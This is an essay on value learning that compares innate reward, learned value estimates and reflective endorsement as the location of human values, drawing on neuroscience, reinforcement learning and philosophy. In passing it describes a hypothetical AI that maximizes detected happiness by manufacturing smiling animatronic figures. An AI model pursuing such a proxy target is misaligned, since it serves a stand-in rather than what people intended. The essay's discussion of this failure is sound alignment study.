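# Where human values reside: innate reward, learned value estimates or reflective endorsement

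## Three candidates and the terms needed to compare them

Value learning is the project of building an AI system that works out what people care about and then acts on it. Researchers disagree about where in a person to look for these values. Some look to the reward signals that evolution built into the brain. Others look to the sense of good and bad that a person learns from those signals over a lifetime. Still others look to the judgments a person stands by after thinking them over. These often agree, so people can discuss "human values" at length without noticing that they mean different things.

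Innate reward, learned value estimates and reflective endorsement can conflict, as they do in a smoker who wants to quit. Nicotine produces reward in the smoker's brain. After enough cigarettes, the thought of lighting one becomes attractive before any nicotine arrives. Yet in a calm moment the smoker wishes the urge were gone. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who works from neuroscience, uses this case in *Valence & Normativity*, part of a series of essays on what he calls valence, the brain's running score of whether the present thought is worth pursuing or dropping. On his account, the thought "smoking right now" scores high, while the thought "my urge to smoke" scores low because the urge stands in the way of quitting. Attention helps determine what the smoker does. Someone who dwells on the expected sensations lights up, but may not if they picture the scene from outside. Byrnes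 calls an urge that the person wishes not to have ego-dystonic. An inclination to honesty, which most people are glad to find in themselves, is ego-syntonic.

An AI assistant might be instructed to serve this smoker's values. If it goes by reward, the nicotine counts in favour of buying more cigarettes. If it goes by what the smoker has learned to find attractive, the craving also counts in favour of buying them, even on days when smoking disappoints. If it goes by what the smoker endorses on reflection, it should help the smoker quit.

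### Reinforcement learning in brief

Reward and learned attraction have precise counterparts in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies how an agent can learn by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. At each step the agent is in some *state*, which consists of everything about its situation that affects what happens next. The smoker's state, for example, is standing on a balcony with a packet in hand. The agent takes an *action*, such as lighting a cigarette or going back inside. The action leads to a new state and yields a *reward*, a single positive or negative number from which the agent learns. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. Later rewards usually count for less, and each step of delay multiplies a reward by the *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1.

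The *value* of a state s under a policy π is the discounted reward the agent can expect from that state onwards:

$$V^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\,r_{t+1}+\gamma\, r_{t+2}+\gamma^{2} r_{t+3}+\cdots \;\middle|\; s_t=s\,\right]$$

The first term is the reward on the next step, and 𝔼 is an average over the ways events might go if the agent follows its policy. An agent seldom knows this quantity exactly, so it learns to predict it from experience. This prediction is called a *value estimate*. Reward and value estimate can differ widely at the same moment. For example, the unopened packet delivers no nicotine, but its value estimate is high because nicotine usually follows.

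The discount factor, γ, can determine whether a state's value is positive or negative. Suppose smoking brings a reward of 10 on the third step and illness brings −50 on the hundredth. With γ at 0.9, the cigarette contributes 8.1 and the illness subtracts less than a hundredth of a point, so the balcony has a value of about 8.1. With γ at 0.99, the cigarette contributes 9.8 and the illness subtracts 18.5, so the value falls to about −8.7. The rewards are the same in both cases, and the formula does not specify which discount factor the smoker should use.

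Many reinforcement learning systems have an actor, which picks actions, and a critic, which estimates value. The critic adjusts its estimates as rewards come in, and the actor shifts towards whatever the critic rates highly. Byrnes expects a brain-like AI to resemble one kind of these systems in *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety series just finished*.

In the formula, "value" means a forecast of reward, whereas a person's values, in the ordinary sense, are what the person cares about. The brain's forecasts may turn out to capture what people care about, but that would have to be discovered, or at least argued for. Using the same word for both makes the claim look true by definition.

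### Who looks where

The view that values are reward draws on a picture of the brain that Byrnes sets out in *Two subsystems*. He assigns more than 90% of the brain, including the cortex, the striatum and the cerebellum, to a Learning Subsystem, which learns from scratch. The rest, centred on the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the Steering Subsystem. It holds the innate drives, which are genetically specified circuits that produce reward in certain situations, such as eating when hungry. Byrnes himself does not identify values with these drives. The clearest proposal that does equate values with reward is Sezener's *Inferring Human Values for Safe AGI Design* (2015), a framework for estimating a person's values from behaviour. It treats a human as an agent maximizing a sum of rewards and searches all possible programs, favouring simple ones, for the program that generates those rewards. Sezener's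 reward function can therefore be almost anything, and placing it in the hypothalamus is a further claim that the framework does not require.

*Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) is the main statement of the learned-value position. It defines human values as "concepts which abstract over situations in which we've previously received rewards". A person comes to prize these concepts for their own sake, and the brain marks them with affect, the pleasant or unpleasant feeling of thinking about them. On this view, values are located in the Learning Subsystem, and two people with much the same drives can end up with different values. The smoker may also attach bad feeling to the idea of being a smoker, so the definition does not simply count smoking as what the smoker values. But Sotala admits that the framework does not fully explain why people act against the desires they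 approve of.

The third position identifies values with reflective endorsement, a person's approval of a desire after considering it. Harry Frankfurt's 1971 account of people's desires about their own desires made the unwilling addict a standard example. John Rawls's "reflective equilibrium", the state in which a person's principles and particular judgments agree after being adjusted to fit each other, is one model of what this reflection might involve. In AI safety, the idea usually takes an idealized form. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 that a powerful AI should extrapolate what humanity would want if it knew more and thought better. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) discusses a system told to do what its operator would want given more knowledge and time to think. Some people hold the position about themselves without any theory. One commenter on an essay about value learning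 reported identifying strongly with his "reflective life goals", and much less with what an observer might infer from his behaviour, such as a wish for comfort or esteem, though he said the strength of this identification seemed unusual.

These positions may not be the only options. In *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, Aronowitz argues that neither the reward of outcomes nor the expected value of actions is a complete answer to where values reside in thought.

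### Cause, encoding and authority

Much of the dispute comes from treating three questions as one. What *caused* a person to have these values? What in the brain *encodes* them, so that someone able to read it would know what the person wants? And which of them have *authority*, meaning that they ought to determine what the person, or an AI acting for the person, does?

In *New version of Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, Byrnes argues that all human desires, including the desires for compassion and justice, come directly or indirectly from the innate reward function. This is his central claim, and it concerns what causes desires, so someone could accept it and still deny that reward is what people value. Byrnes comes close to denying that himself. In *Valence & Normativity*, he warns against treating innate drives as goals. A goal such as getting out of debt consists of concepts that a person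 learned during life, while a drive is a small mechanism that emits a signal under certain conditions and contains no concept of debt. To identify people's "values", he prefers to ask them what their values are and write down the answer. He can therefore consistently trace values to reward, treat valence as the brain's working measure of desire, and reserve the word "values" for what people profess, so quoting him on only one of these points would misrepresent his position.

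Evidence that the brain encodes a value does not show that the person should act on it, even though brain data look much more solid than opinions. *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes training foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind chatbots, on recordings of human brain activity. The promising signals it lists include those from regions involved in valuation, such as the ventral striatum, a deep structure associated with reward prediction. Part of the appeal is that some of this activity is automatic, which the paper takes to give it a degree of objectivity that ratings lack. That may be true of the activity as evidence of what the brain encodes, but in the smoker an automatic signal would presumably reflect the craving for a cigarette, and its being automatic is no reason to act on it. *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics* (2025)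 accepts that brains and artificial agents can both count as systems that maintain value functions, but treats the question of which values they *ought* to learn as a separate one about welfare.

The cause of a value also need not have authority over the person who holds it. Soares points out that people who learn why natural selection made sex pleasurable do not conclude that contraception is abhorrent or feel any duty to serve the process that made them.

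Still, facts about what caused a value can bear on its authority. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, discuss arguments that a moral belief deserves less trust if evolution gave it to people for reasons unconnected with its truth. They rank these among the best arguments from empirical evidence for changing one's values, and they argue that such arguments constrain any solution to the alignment problem, the problem of getting capable AI systems to act in line with the right values. But these arguments also need the premise that an origin of that kind discredits a value, and people apply this premise selectively. A smoker who learns that the craving comes from nicotine acting on reward circuits will probably find it easier to dismiss, while a parent who learns that love for a child also began in innate drives will probably go on loving the child and see no reason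 to stop. Both the craving and the love have causes in the brain's reward system, so having such a cause cannot be what separates the two cases.

### Why a value learner needs a definition

Byrnes suspects that the question of what values are is mostly an argument about definitions. That may be right for someone describing the brain, but the definition matters to someone building a value learner because it determines what the machine measures and then tries to bring about.

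The need is greatest in ambitious value learning, which Rohin Shah's *What is ambitious value learning?* defines as learning an explicit utility function from human behaviour. The function scores possible histories and captures what humans care about, so that an AI maximizing it can do better for people than they could do for themselves. A system that merely imitated the smoker would buy cigarettes at the smoker's usual rate. To do better, it has to know which of those purchases were mistakes. Mindermann and Armstrong show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that observation alone cannot settle this when the observer does not know how rational the agent is. A smoker who loves smoking and plans well may make the same purchases as one who hates it and plans badly.

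Sotala gives a simpler example. In an experiment on self-control, three-year-olds chose between a tray of five treats and a tray of two, knowing that they would receive the tray they did *not* point at. Many pointed at the five anyway. An observer who equated choice with preference would conclude that these children prefer fewer treats. The standard economic notion of preference maps a situation to a choice and leaves out the reasons, so the observer cannot use it to correct this mistake. It also doesn't help when the world changes. American law once held that landowners controlled the air above their land without limit. When aeroplanes arrived, deciding whether flights should count as trespass required knowing what people had wanted from the old rule, which a list of past choices does not reveal.

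Soares argues that intelligence alone would not make an AI do what people intended, because understanding their intentions and being motivated to act on them are different properties, and designers must build in the second. If they build in the wrong target, the system will pursue that target. Soares discusses a 2001 proposal to train a system to recognize happiness from faces, voices and posture, and then have a more capable one produce as much of it as possible. Such a system would do best by manufacturing vast numbers of cheap animatronic figures that smile. Asking the operators to specify the target does not solve the problem either, because people have poor introspective access to their own goals.

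*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examined whether alignment research defines values. It started with four heavily cited papers, gathered 576 works from 2016 to 2024 that cite them, favoured the most cited, and kept 94 that dealt centrally with value alignment. Of these, 79% neither defined nor described values and 82% used preferences as a stand-in, yet 90% treated values as measurable.

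The sample was bound to lean towards preferences, because three of the four papers it was grown from have human preferences or human feedback in their titles. Annotators also agreed only about 75% of the time on whether a given paper defined values. Corrected for chance, their agreement was roughly 0.2 to 0.5, depending on the measure, where 1 would be perfect. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but annotators would have to have misread a great many papers for the 79% to really be a minority.

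*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) makes the same complaint, that researchers rarely deal explicitly with the difference between values and preferences, and describes a practical consequence. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, its annotators considered whether answers were helpful, honest and harmless, but the training method collapsed their feedback into a single reward signal, so a deep moral commitment and a passing taste entered it in the same form. If the smoker were one of the annotators, the signal would include both the craving and the resolution to quit, without any record of which one the smoker disowns.

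Smart and colleagues want the field to draw on anthropology and to treat values as things people construct in particular social and cultural settings. This goes further than most value-learning researchers do, and it fits poorly with reward, value estimates and reflective endorsement, since all three place values inside one person's head. A designer who chose any of them would still have to decide whose values to look for, and 91% of the surveyed papers named no particular group of people.

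## Values as innate reward

Some things are good or bad for a newborn before it has learned anything. Warmth and milk calm it, and pain makes it scream. The view that values are innate reward starts from the circuits behind these reactions, which keep working in adults.

### From the body to a teaching signal

The hypothalamus, at the base of the brain, monitors the state of the body, including its temperature and the levels of sugar and salt in the blood. The brainstem, which joins the brain to the spinal cord, receives its own input from the senses. Genetically specified circuits in these two regions combine this information and trigger responses. In *Two subsystems*, Byrnes compares them to "business logic", the part of a company's software that contains rules such as which form to attach to a tax return in each state. For example, when an animal is undernourished, the circuits make it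 feel hungry, reduce its fertility and sensitivity to pain, and start rewarding the cortex for getting food.

Reward in this sense is a signal inside the brain. As Byrnes points out in *Social drives 1* (2025), cheese itself is not a reward, but eating it will probably trigger reward signals in a hungry mouse. After a large meal, the same mouthful may trigger little or no reward signal.

The sensors that feed these circuits are crude. When a dark blob expands in the upper part of a mouse's field of view, which often means a bird is coming, the mouse's brainstem responds and the mouse runs. The visual cortex can recognize birds far better, but it learns its categories from experience, so it has no fixed set of "bird" neurons that the genome could wire to an escape circuit. According to Byrnes, this is why vision has a second processing centre in the brainstem, the superior colliculus, and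 why taste and smell also have separate innate pathways.

To affect later behaviour, reward has to change what the animal has learned. Much of this work falls to dopamine, a chemical that cells in the midbrain release into the striatum and the cortex. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague argued that the firing of these cells matches a quantity from reinforcement learning called the temporal-difference error:

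$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

Here r is the reward just received, V(s) is the value estimate before the step, V(s′) is the estimate after it, and γ is the discount factor. The brain then raises or lowers its estimate for the earlier state by some fraction of δ. *Evidentialism about Reward* (De Font-Reaulx, 2026) gives the example of a mouse that hears a sound and then receives cheese worth a reward of 1. If the mouse expected nothing, δ is 1 and its estimate for the sound goes up. Once that estimate has reached 1, δ is 0 when the cheese arrives, because the mouse expected it. If the cheese then doesn't arrive, δ is −1 and the estimate falls.

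Dopamine signals how much better or worse events turn out than an animal predicted, rather than how much reward it is getting. A person whose life is reliably good could therefore show very little of this signal. *Three Faces of Desire*, a Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews article on a book by the philosopher Timothy Schroeder, notes that dopamine cells also respond to novelty and uncertainty. About 14% of those in the midbrain fire in response to unpleasant stimuli such as pain, at least while the animal might be able to control them.

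### What is known and what is conjecture

It is textbook neuroscience that cells in the hypothalamus help control hunger and thirst, and decades of experiments support the idea that dopamine carries something like a prediction error. Byrnes adds two bolder claims, both of which he kept when he revised his series in January 2026. One is that the Learning Subsystem learns from scratch, so its output is useless at first. The other, his central claim, is that all human motivation starts in the Steering Subsystem.

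Neuroscientists and psychologists disagree about whether the cortex learns from scratch. In *New version of Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, Byrnes lists the computational neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly among those who think it does. Byrnes lists most evolutionary psychologists, including Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, among the opponents, who think evolution built specialized modules into the cortex. If they are right, some of what people care about might be innate but located outside the hypothalamus and brainstem.

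The revised series offers several arguments for the second claim. One concerns MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns to play games by planning with a model it builds itself. If its reward function always returned zero, it would make random moves forever and never develop a concern for justice. Another is that researchers have found small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that orchestrate parenting and sociability, just as they have for aggression. Finally, a cortex that only predicted its sensory inputs would contain claims about what is the case, and Byrnes agrees with David Hume that such claims alone cannot establish what *ought* to be the case.

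The rodent evidence is the most persuasive of these, because it concerns brains and covers motives that people are reluctant to trace to the hypothalamus. The MuZero argument shows that one family of algorithms needs reward to start learning. This supports the view that human values are innate reward only if people run an algorithm of that family, which is open to question. *AI Alignment and Human Reward* points out that humans seem to use multiple systems for learning values. If these systems use different reward functions, there is no single human reward function. People may have no reward function at all if reinforcement learning is a poor model of human choice.

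The newest support for Byrnes's division between learning and steering regions comes from counting cell types. Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, draw on atlases that classify cells from the whole mouse brain by which genes are active in them. The learning regions, which are the cortex, hippocampus, striatum and cerebellum, repeat largely the same types of neuron. Steering regions deep in the brain, such as the hypothalamus and brainstem, have fewer neurons but far more types. As the number of neurons grows, the number of types rises slowly in the learning regions and steeply in the steering regions. Evolution could produce this pattern if it enlarged a general-purpose learner by copying its parts and extended a set of innate rules by adding new circuits, each with its own kind of cell.

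Chen and Macosko also collect evidence linking particular drives to particular cells. In rodents, stimulating specific groups of cells can produce thirst, itch, nausea, the urge to breathe, and something like the experience of social isolation. Human patients have reported despair, shame and extreme generosity when doctors stimulated their midbrain or hypothalamus.

This is weaker support than it may appear. Chen and Macosko thank Byrnes for inspiring the subsystem concept and helping with the writing, so they did not arrive at their interpretation independently, although the atlas data do not depend on him. A large variety of cell types also need not mean a complicated reward function. Swallowing, their own example, requires a circuit that activates dozens of head muscles in sequence while keeping track of breathing. A brainstem full of such circuits would contain a great many cell types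 even if it never sent the cortex any reward. An essay in the magazine Asterisk is enthusiastic about Byrnes's theory but describes it as "far from validated in its details", which seems about right.

### Why evolution rewards stand-ins for fitness

Survival and reproduction would work badly as direct rewards because, as the essay in Asterisk explains, they come too late for an animal to learn from. An animal can't use a lesson taught by its own death. Evolution instead attached reward to intermediate things such as food and warmth, and also to play and exploration, which are of little use at the time but build skills that the animal needs later. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, uses Donald Campbell's term "vicarious selectors" for such stand-ins, which do the work of natural selection in advance. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a poisonous berry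 before the poison can kill it.

Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto turned this idea into a definition in 2009. For a given learning agent A, the optimal reward function is

$$r^{*}=\arg\max_{r\in R}\;\mathbb{E}_{E\sim P(E)}\;\mathbb{E}_{h\sim\langle A(r),E\rangle}\big[F(h)\big]$$

The formula defines the best reward function r, from a set R of candidates, as the one that gives agents the highest average fitness. An agent with reward function r lives and learns in an environment E, which produces a life history h. The fitness function F, which the agent never sees, scores that history. The scores are averaged over many lives and over P(E), the distribution of environments that agents of this kind are likely to meet.

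In one of their simulations, an agent's fitness depended only on how much time it spent not hungry, but it could not eat while thirsty. The reward functions that worked best also took account of thirst, although thirst affected fitness only by preventing the agent from eating. Because the agent had a limited lifetime in which to learn, it did better when its reward function drew it to water directly than when it had to discover that drinking made eating possible.

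Reward can therefore differ from fitness even when evolution has selected the best possible reward function, because which function is best depends on the learner and its environment. A change in that environment can widen the difference. Caribou still time their migration by day length, but the plants they eat respond to temperature, and Chen and Macosko describe how climate change has made the two schedules diverge. The human appetite for sugar also evolved in an environment that has since changed.

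Singh, Lewis and Barto consider a reward function good if it leads a naive learner towards successful behaviour. Nothing in its design implies that someone who has learned the behaviour should care about the rewards that guided the learning. This is a difficulty for anyone who wants to identify values with innate reward.

### A possible circuit for sympathy

The view that values are innate reward easily explains our responses to food, pain and thirst. To cover human values, it also has to explain kindness in terms of innate reward. This is harder because nothing in the hypothalamus represents what a divorce is, so it is unclear how news of a friend's divorce could produce a negative reward. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes proposes a circuit that would do this in five steps.

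1. Innate detectors in the brainstem respond to faces, voices and ways of moving. They switch on a signal that Byrnes calls the "thinking of a conspecific" flag, a conspecific being a member of one's own species. The brain also learns to predict this flag, so that merely thinking about a friend can switch it on.
2. The flag briefly turns attention away from one's own bodily feelings. For a fraction of a second, any activity in the cortex that represents a feeling reflects how the friend seems to feel.
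3. A predictor that has learned to recognize one's own pleasure and displeasure picks up this activity. Because the flag is on, its output now stands for the friend's pleasure or displeasure.
4. A setting that runs from friend to enemy fixes the sign. A friend's pleasure produces positive reward and a friend's pain negative reward, while for an enemy it is the other way round.
5. A momentary jump in arousal, which depends on how much the encounter seems to matter, makes the result larger or smaller.

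In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes calls this circuit's output Sympathy Reward when the other person is a friend or idol who is not thinking about oneself, and Approval Reward when the friend is thinking about oneself.

Byrnes is confident about the innate detectors and the learned predictors, and he feels "pretty good" about the trick with attention. He calls the social circuit new, speculative and oversimplified at best. He does not know where in the brain the flag is, but guesses that it is a cell group in the medial preoptic hypothalamus. Some suggestive evidence comes from rats, which will free another rat from a restraint only if they feel friendly towards it. Byrnes concedes that a much simpler mechanism could explain such results. Perhaps contented rats squeak in a particular way, and hearing the squeak is innately rewarding.

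If the circuit exists as described, it responds to how the friend *seems* to be doing, so a person can stop the negative reward by helping the friend or by looking away and thinking about something else. Byrnes thinks the same incentive leads people to persuade themselves that a sufferer is fine, is an enemy, or is not quite a person. He thinks people's continued attention to a suffering friend is what needs explaining, and his explanation includes Approval Reward, anxiety and other drives.

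Someone who cares about a friend wants the friend to recover, and would be dismayed to discover that they had only arranged not to notice the friend's suffering. Sympathy Reward may well be why people care about their friends, but they care about the friends rather than the reward. If caring consisted in getting the reward, looking away would be as good as helping whenever it ended the discomfort equally well, and almost nobody would accept that about their own friendships.

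### Theories that put desire or values here

Schroeder's *Three Faces of Desire* (2004) contains the most developed philosophical theory of this kind. Someone who wants tea tends to make some, enjoys the thought of it and keeps returning to that thought. Schroeder argues that desire is the common cause of these effects, which he locates in the brain's dopamine system, whereas most philosophers have identified desire with just one of the effects, usually the tendency to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) summarizes his theory as the claim that an organism desires p if it uses representations of p to drive reward-based learning.

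On Schroeder's theory, pleasure is one of the effects of desire rather than part of desire itself. Carolyn Morillo disagrees, identifying pleasure with the activity of the dopamine system. Two findings favour Schroeder. Rats deprived of that system can still enjoy tastes, according to studies cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and some drugs cause pleasure without acting through the system.

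His theory, however, locates desire only partly in innate reward, since much of what people desire through this innate machinery is learned. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he counts two kinds of representation as intrinsic desires, meaning desires for things for their own sake. Some are in the lateral hypothalamus and concern the body's set points, such as the right level of blood sugar. Others are in the cortex and concern things in the outside world. A parent might therefore come to desire a child's happiness for its own sake, if the thought of it can drive dopamine without relying on any other association.

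The reviewer's best objection concerns a hungry child who reaches for a bread roll. Because appetite for food comes and goes, Schroeder treats it as a means to something stable, namely keeping the blood chemistry near its set point. It is hard to believe that this is all the child wants for its own sake. The theory also implies that a creature unable to move or feel could have desires if it could represent things and learn in the right way. Schroeder can reply that science often revises beliefs about familiar things. That reply is fair for the creature, since nobody has encountered one, but less so for the child, because wanting the roll is the kind of fact the theory is meant to explain.

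In AI safety, *Mammalian Value Systems* (Sarma and Hay, 2016) comes closest to placing human values in evolutionarily old brain circuits shared across mammals. It adopts Jaak Panksepp and Lucy Biven's list of seven mammalian emotional systems: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic or grief, and play. Each system is roughly linked to particular brain regions. Care, for example, involves part of the hypothalamus and the hormone oxytocin, while rage and fear involve parts of the amygdala, hypothalamus and midbrain. This anatomy does not quite fit Byrnes's account, because he assigns the amygdala to the Learning Subsystem.

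Sarma and Hay treat mammalian values as only one of three components of human values, alongside human cognition and several thousand years of social and cultural history. They propose giving a machine the mammalian values as a starting guess and having it learn the rest by observation. A household robot that began with some grasp of attachment might need fewer examples to learn not to cook the family cat. This use of innate drives seems sensible even if the drives are a poor guide to what an adult values.

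Aronowitz sets out the purest version of the view that values are innate reward, which she calls the "simple reward theory", in order to criticize it. On this theory, to value something is to experience reward in its presence, or when taking part in situations connected with its existence or well-being. For instance, a woman who values her sister experiences reward when the sister is around and doing well. But a reward signal is only a quantity at a moment and doesn't specify what the reward was for. If the sisters are eating a good fish dinner, the same signal might come from the company or from the fish. Only the surroundings connect the reward to its object, and they usually contain several possible objects.

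Byrnes avoids this problem by distinguishing drives from learned goals. In *Social drives 1*, he explains that a concept active just before a reward arrives comes to seem good in itself, and this concept supplies the object that the reward signal lacks. He adds that desires last only while they capture a real pattern in the reward, because the brain otherwise soon unlearns them. Innate reward thus continues to control what people want, although they do not want the reward itself.

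### Electrodes

If values were reward, more reward should mean more of what a person cares about, whatever the source of the reward. In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner found a way to test something close to this. They implanted electrodes in the brains of rats and gave each rat a lever that sent a small current through its electrode. One rat, with its electrode in the septal area, pressed the lever more than 7,500 times in 12 hours of testing and almost stopped when the current was off. In 1965 Routtenberg and Lindy gave hungry rats one hour a day to press for either food or stimulation, and some of the rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus chose stimulation and starved.

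Unlike a rat, a person who stimulates her own brain can say whether she endorses doing so. In 1986, Portenoy and colleagues described a patient who had an electrode implanted in her thalamus to relieve chronic pain. It also produced erotic sensations. At the worst stage, she stimulated herself all day, neglected her family and hygiene, and developed a sore on the fingertip she used to turn the dial. She also begged her relatives to keep the device away from her, then demanded it back. This is a single, unusual case. But if her values were whatever produced the most reward, she must have been mistaken about what she cared about when she begged them to keep it away.

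A defender of the reward view can answer that the electrode did not produce genuine reward. In the mouse example, a reward of 1 raises the estimate until it reaches 1, and then δ is zero and learning stops. If a current or a drug instead keeps δ at 1 or more, however high the estimate has climbed, and each press adds a tenth of δ, the estimate will be at least 10 after a hundred presses and will still be rising. David Redish made a similar assumption in his 2004 model of addiction to drugs such as cocaine. On this reading, the rat's learning process is corrupted, so its behaviour is not a sign of what it values.

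De Font-Reaulx develops a related answer into a full theory. He uses "nativism" for the view that human reward consists of innate signals from things such as food, sex and injury. He objects that this view makes science and love mere means to those signals, and makes the ideal life one spent pressing a button. He instead treats reward signals as evidence. The brain uses signals from the eye to estimate how far away an object is, and he argues that the mind likewise uses reward signals to estimate a separate, hidden quantity. He calls this quantity basic value, and thinks it is what the mind is really trying to obtain. On this view, an artificial signal from an electrode is like an optical illusion, and someone who knows where it came from can discount it.

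He shows mathematically that ordinary temporal-difference learning still converges on the right estimates if the signal is sometimes too high and sometimes too low but equals basic value on average. It does not converge on them if the signal is systematically wrong, as it would be if basic value lay in healthy eating and the signal tracked sugar.

Treating reward as evidence about value handles the electrode case well, but it means that reward and value are different things. An observer with a perfect record of every reward signal would still have to work out which ones were misleading. De Font-Reaulx defines basic value by its role, as a quantity that regulates motivation in proportion to its size, and leaves open whether anything in the world makes the mind's estimates of it accurate. That definition may be enough to explain behaviour, but it does not show an outsider how to find out what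 a particular person's basic value is.

### The experience machine

Robert Nozick's experience machine (1974) is a thought experiment that raises the same question as the rat experiments. The machine could give a person any experiences they liked, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while they floated in a tank with electrodes attached to their brain. Nozick expected people to refuse a lifetime of this, and concluded that things other than experience matter to them.

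Most people refuse to enter the experience machine, but how many depends greatly on how the question is framed. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, 77% said they would not enter and 13% said they would. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven reported in 2018 that 29% of their participants would plug in, but 53% would take a pill with a similar effect. In 2010, Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine learning that they had been in such a machine all along. When told nothing about their real lives, 46% chose to stay connected, compared with 87% when told that they were really in a maximum-security prison.

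So part of the resistance comes from people's attachment to the lives they already have, and part from a dislike of tanks and electrodes. These results weaken the argument that people care about reality above everything else. They provide less support for the claim that people care only about experience, since 54% of De Brigard's students would have left a satisfactory life for an unknown one just because it was real.

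Defenders of the reward view can reply that Nozick's machine supplies pleasant experiences, and that pleasure is distinct from reward, as Schroeder holds. But the objection can be restated with a machine that maximizes the reward signal instead. A better reply is that people make the choice *before* they enter, with brains that already react to the thought of leaving everyone behind. Byrnes's account in *Social drives 1* fits this reply. He writes that Sympathy Reward gives people some motivation to put unhappy people into experience machines, even against their wishes, but that Approval Reward pushes the other way and generally wins. On this account, innate drives would explain the refusal as much as the temptation.

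That plausibly explains why people refuse. But the machine would by hypothesis deliver more reward over a lifetime than life outside, so someone whose values consisted in getting reward would have a strong reason to enter. If innate drives make people turn it down, those drives have produced people who want something other than reward.

### Heroin

Far more people have faced a milder version of this choice. The reward circuits of someone who has never tried heroin would respond to it very strongly. If their values were whatever those circuits would reward, they would value heroin without knowing it. It seems much more natural to say they do not value it at all.

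One reply is that the person is good at forecasting reward. They expect withdrawal, poverty and the loss of people they love to outweigh a short period of intense reward. This must be partly true, but it makes the refusal depend on the side effects. If the drug caused no addiction or damage, some people might accept it, and others would probably still say they did not want their contentment to come from an injection.

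The better reply is to read the theory as covering only rewards that a person has actually had. On Schroeder's definition, someone desires heroin only if their representation of heroin already drives learning, and there is no reason to think it does in someone who has never taken it. Aronowitz's simple reward theory gives the same answer if "experience reward" means reward that has occurred rather than reward that would occur. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* describes a mechanism that would produce this result, in which the brain revises a desire when an event brings more or less reward than the desire had predicted. A reward that has never occurred therefore hasn't revised any desire. If the person does take heroin, the revision may be drastic, and on this view they will have acquired a new desire.

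On this reading, the reward theory gets the case right. But what the person wants now depends on their past rewards, what they have learned from them, and things they have only heard about. De Font-Reaulx gives the example of someone who wants a doughnut less after reading that it contains 600 calories, although they have received no new reward. A warning about heroin can have the same effect. If one identical twin avoids the drug after hearing such a warning and the other has just become addicted to it, their innate drives still began with the same genetic specification. An observer would have to look at what each twin had learned to find out why only one of them wants heroin.

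## Values as learned value estimates

One twin has learned to expect a great deal from heroin, and the other has learned to expect ruin. If values are learned value estimates, this difference in prediction is a difference in values. On this view, people learn their values from reward, which would explain how they come to care about things that no innate circuit could recognize, such as money, a football club or a constitution.

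### How value moves backwards

The usual model of this process is temporal-difference learning. After each step, the learner changes its estimate for the state it has just left:

$$V(s)\leftarrow V(s)+\alpha\big[\,r+\gamma V(s')-V(s)\,\big]$$

The term in brackets is the prediction error δ, which dopamine seems to signal. The learning rate α is the fraction of this error by which the estimate moves.

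Suppose a light comes on, a lever slides out of the wall, food drops into a dish, and a rat eats it. The rat gets a reward of 1 for eating and none for anything else. All estimates start at zero, α is 0.5 and γ is 0.9.

On the first trial, the rat learns nothing about the light or the lever, because what follows each of them has an estimate of zero. When the rat eats, the error is 1 and the food's estimate rises to 0.5. On the second trial, the lever leads to food with an estimate of 0.5, so the error is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 and the lever's estimate rises to 0.225. On the third trial, the light leads to the lever, so the error is 0.9 × 0.225, or about 0.2, and the light's estimate rises to about 0.1.

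| After trial | Light | Lever | Food |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.101 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| Many | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

The light brings no reward itself, so its value estimate comes entirely from the estimate for the lever, which comes from the estimate for the food. Sotala sees the same spread in phobias. Someone who fears snakes may turn down a trip to the zoo, then become anxious about situations in which a friend might suggest the zoo, and then about whatever tends to lead to those situations.

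### Stored estimates and planned ones

After training, this method has stored only the number 0.81 for the light, with no record that food followed it. Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, describe such estimates as cached. They are available instantly, but they go out of date. Suppose the food now makes the rat ill, so eating it gives a reward of −1. With the same α and γ, the light's estimate stays at 0.81 for the first two trials, falls to zero on the fifth and becomes negative only on the sixth.

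A rat that plans can do better. If it knows that the light leads to the lever and the lever to the food, and has found out that the food is bad, it can work out at once that the light leads to something bad. This takes a model of the world and a search through possible futures, and the computation needed grows quickly as those futures branch. Dayan and Berridge think a brain has good reason to use both methods. When their estimates differ, the brain may use whichever is less uncertain, which would favour planning early in learning and cached estimates later.

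A cached estimate can explain why the smoker still reaches for the packet after a week of disappointing cigarettes, while a planned one can explain why the same smoker puts it back after thinking about lung disease. Anyone who identifies values with value estimates therefore has to say which kind they mean. People also combine the two, since they seldom plan all the way to the final reward. A chess player, for example, looks a few moves ahead and then relies on a learned sense of whether the position is good.

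### Valence guesses and how justice acquires valence

Byrnes applies the idea to thoughts. In the *Introduction* to his valence series, he describes a brain in which one part proposes thoughts and another scores them. A thought with positive valence stays, and if it includes a plan to move, the movement will probably follow. A thought with negative valence gives way to a new one, chosen partly at random. Byrnes compares this to a swimming bacterium, which either keeps going in one direction or tumbles into a new one.

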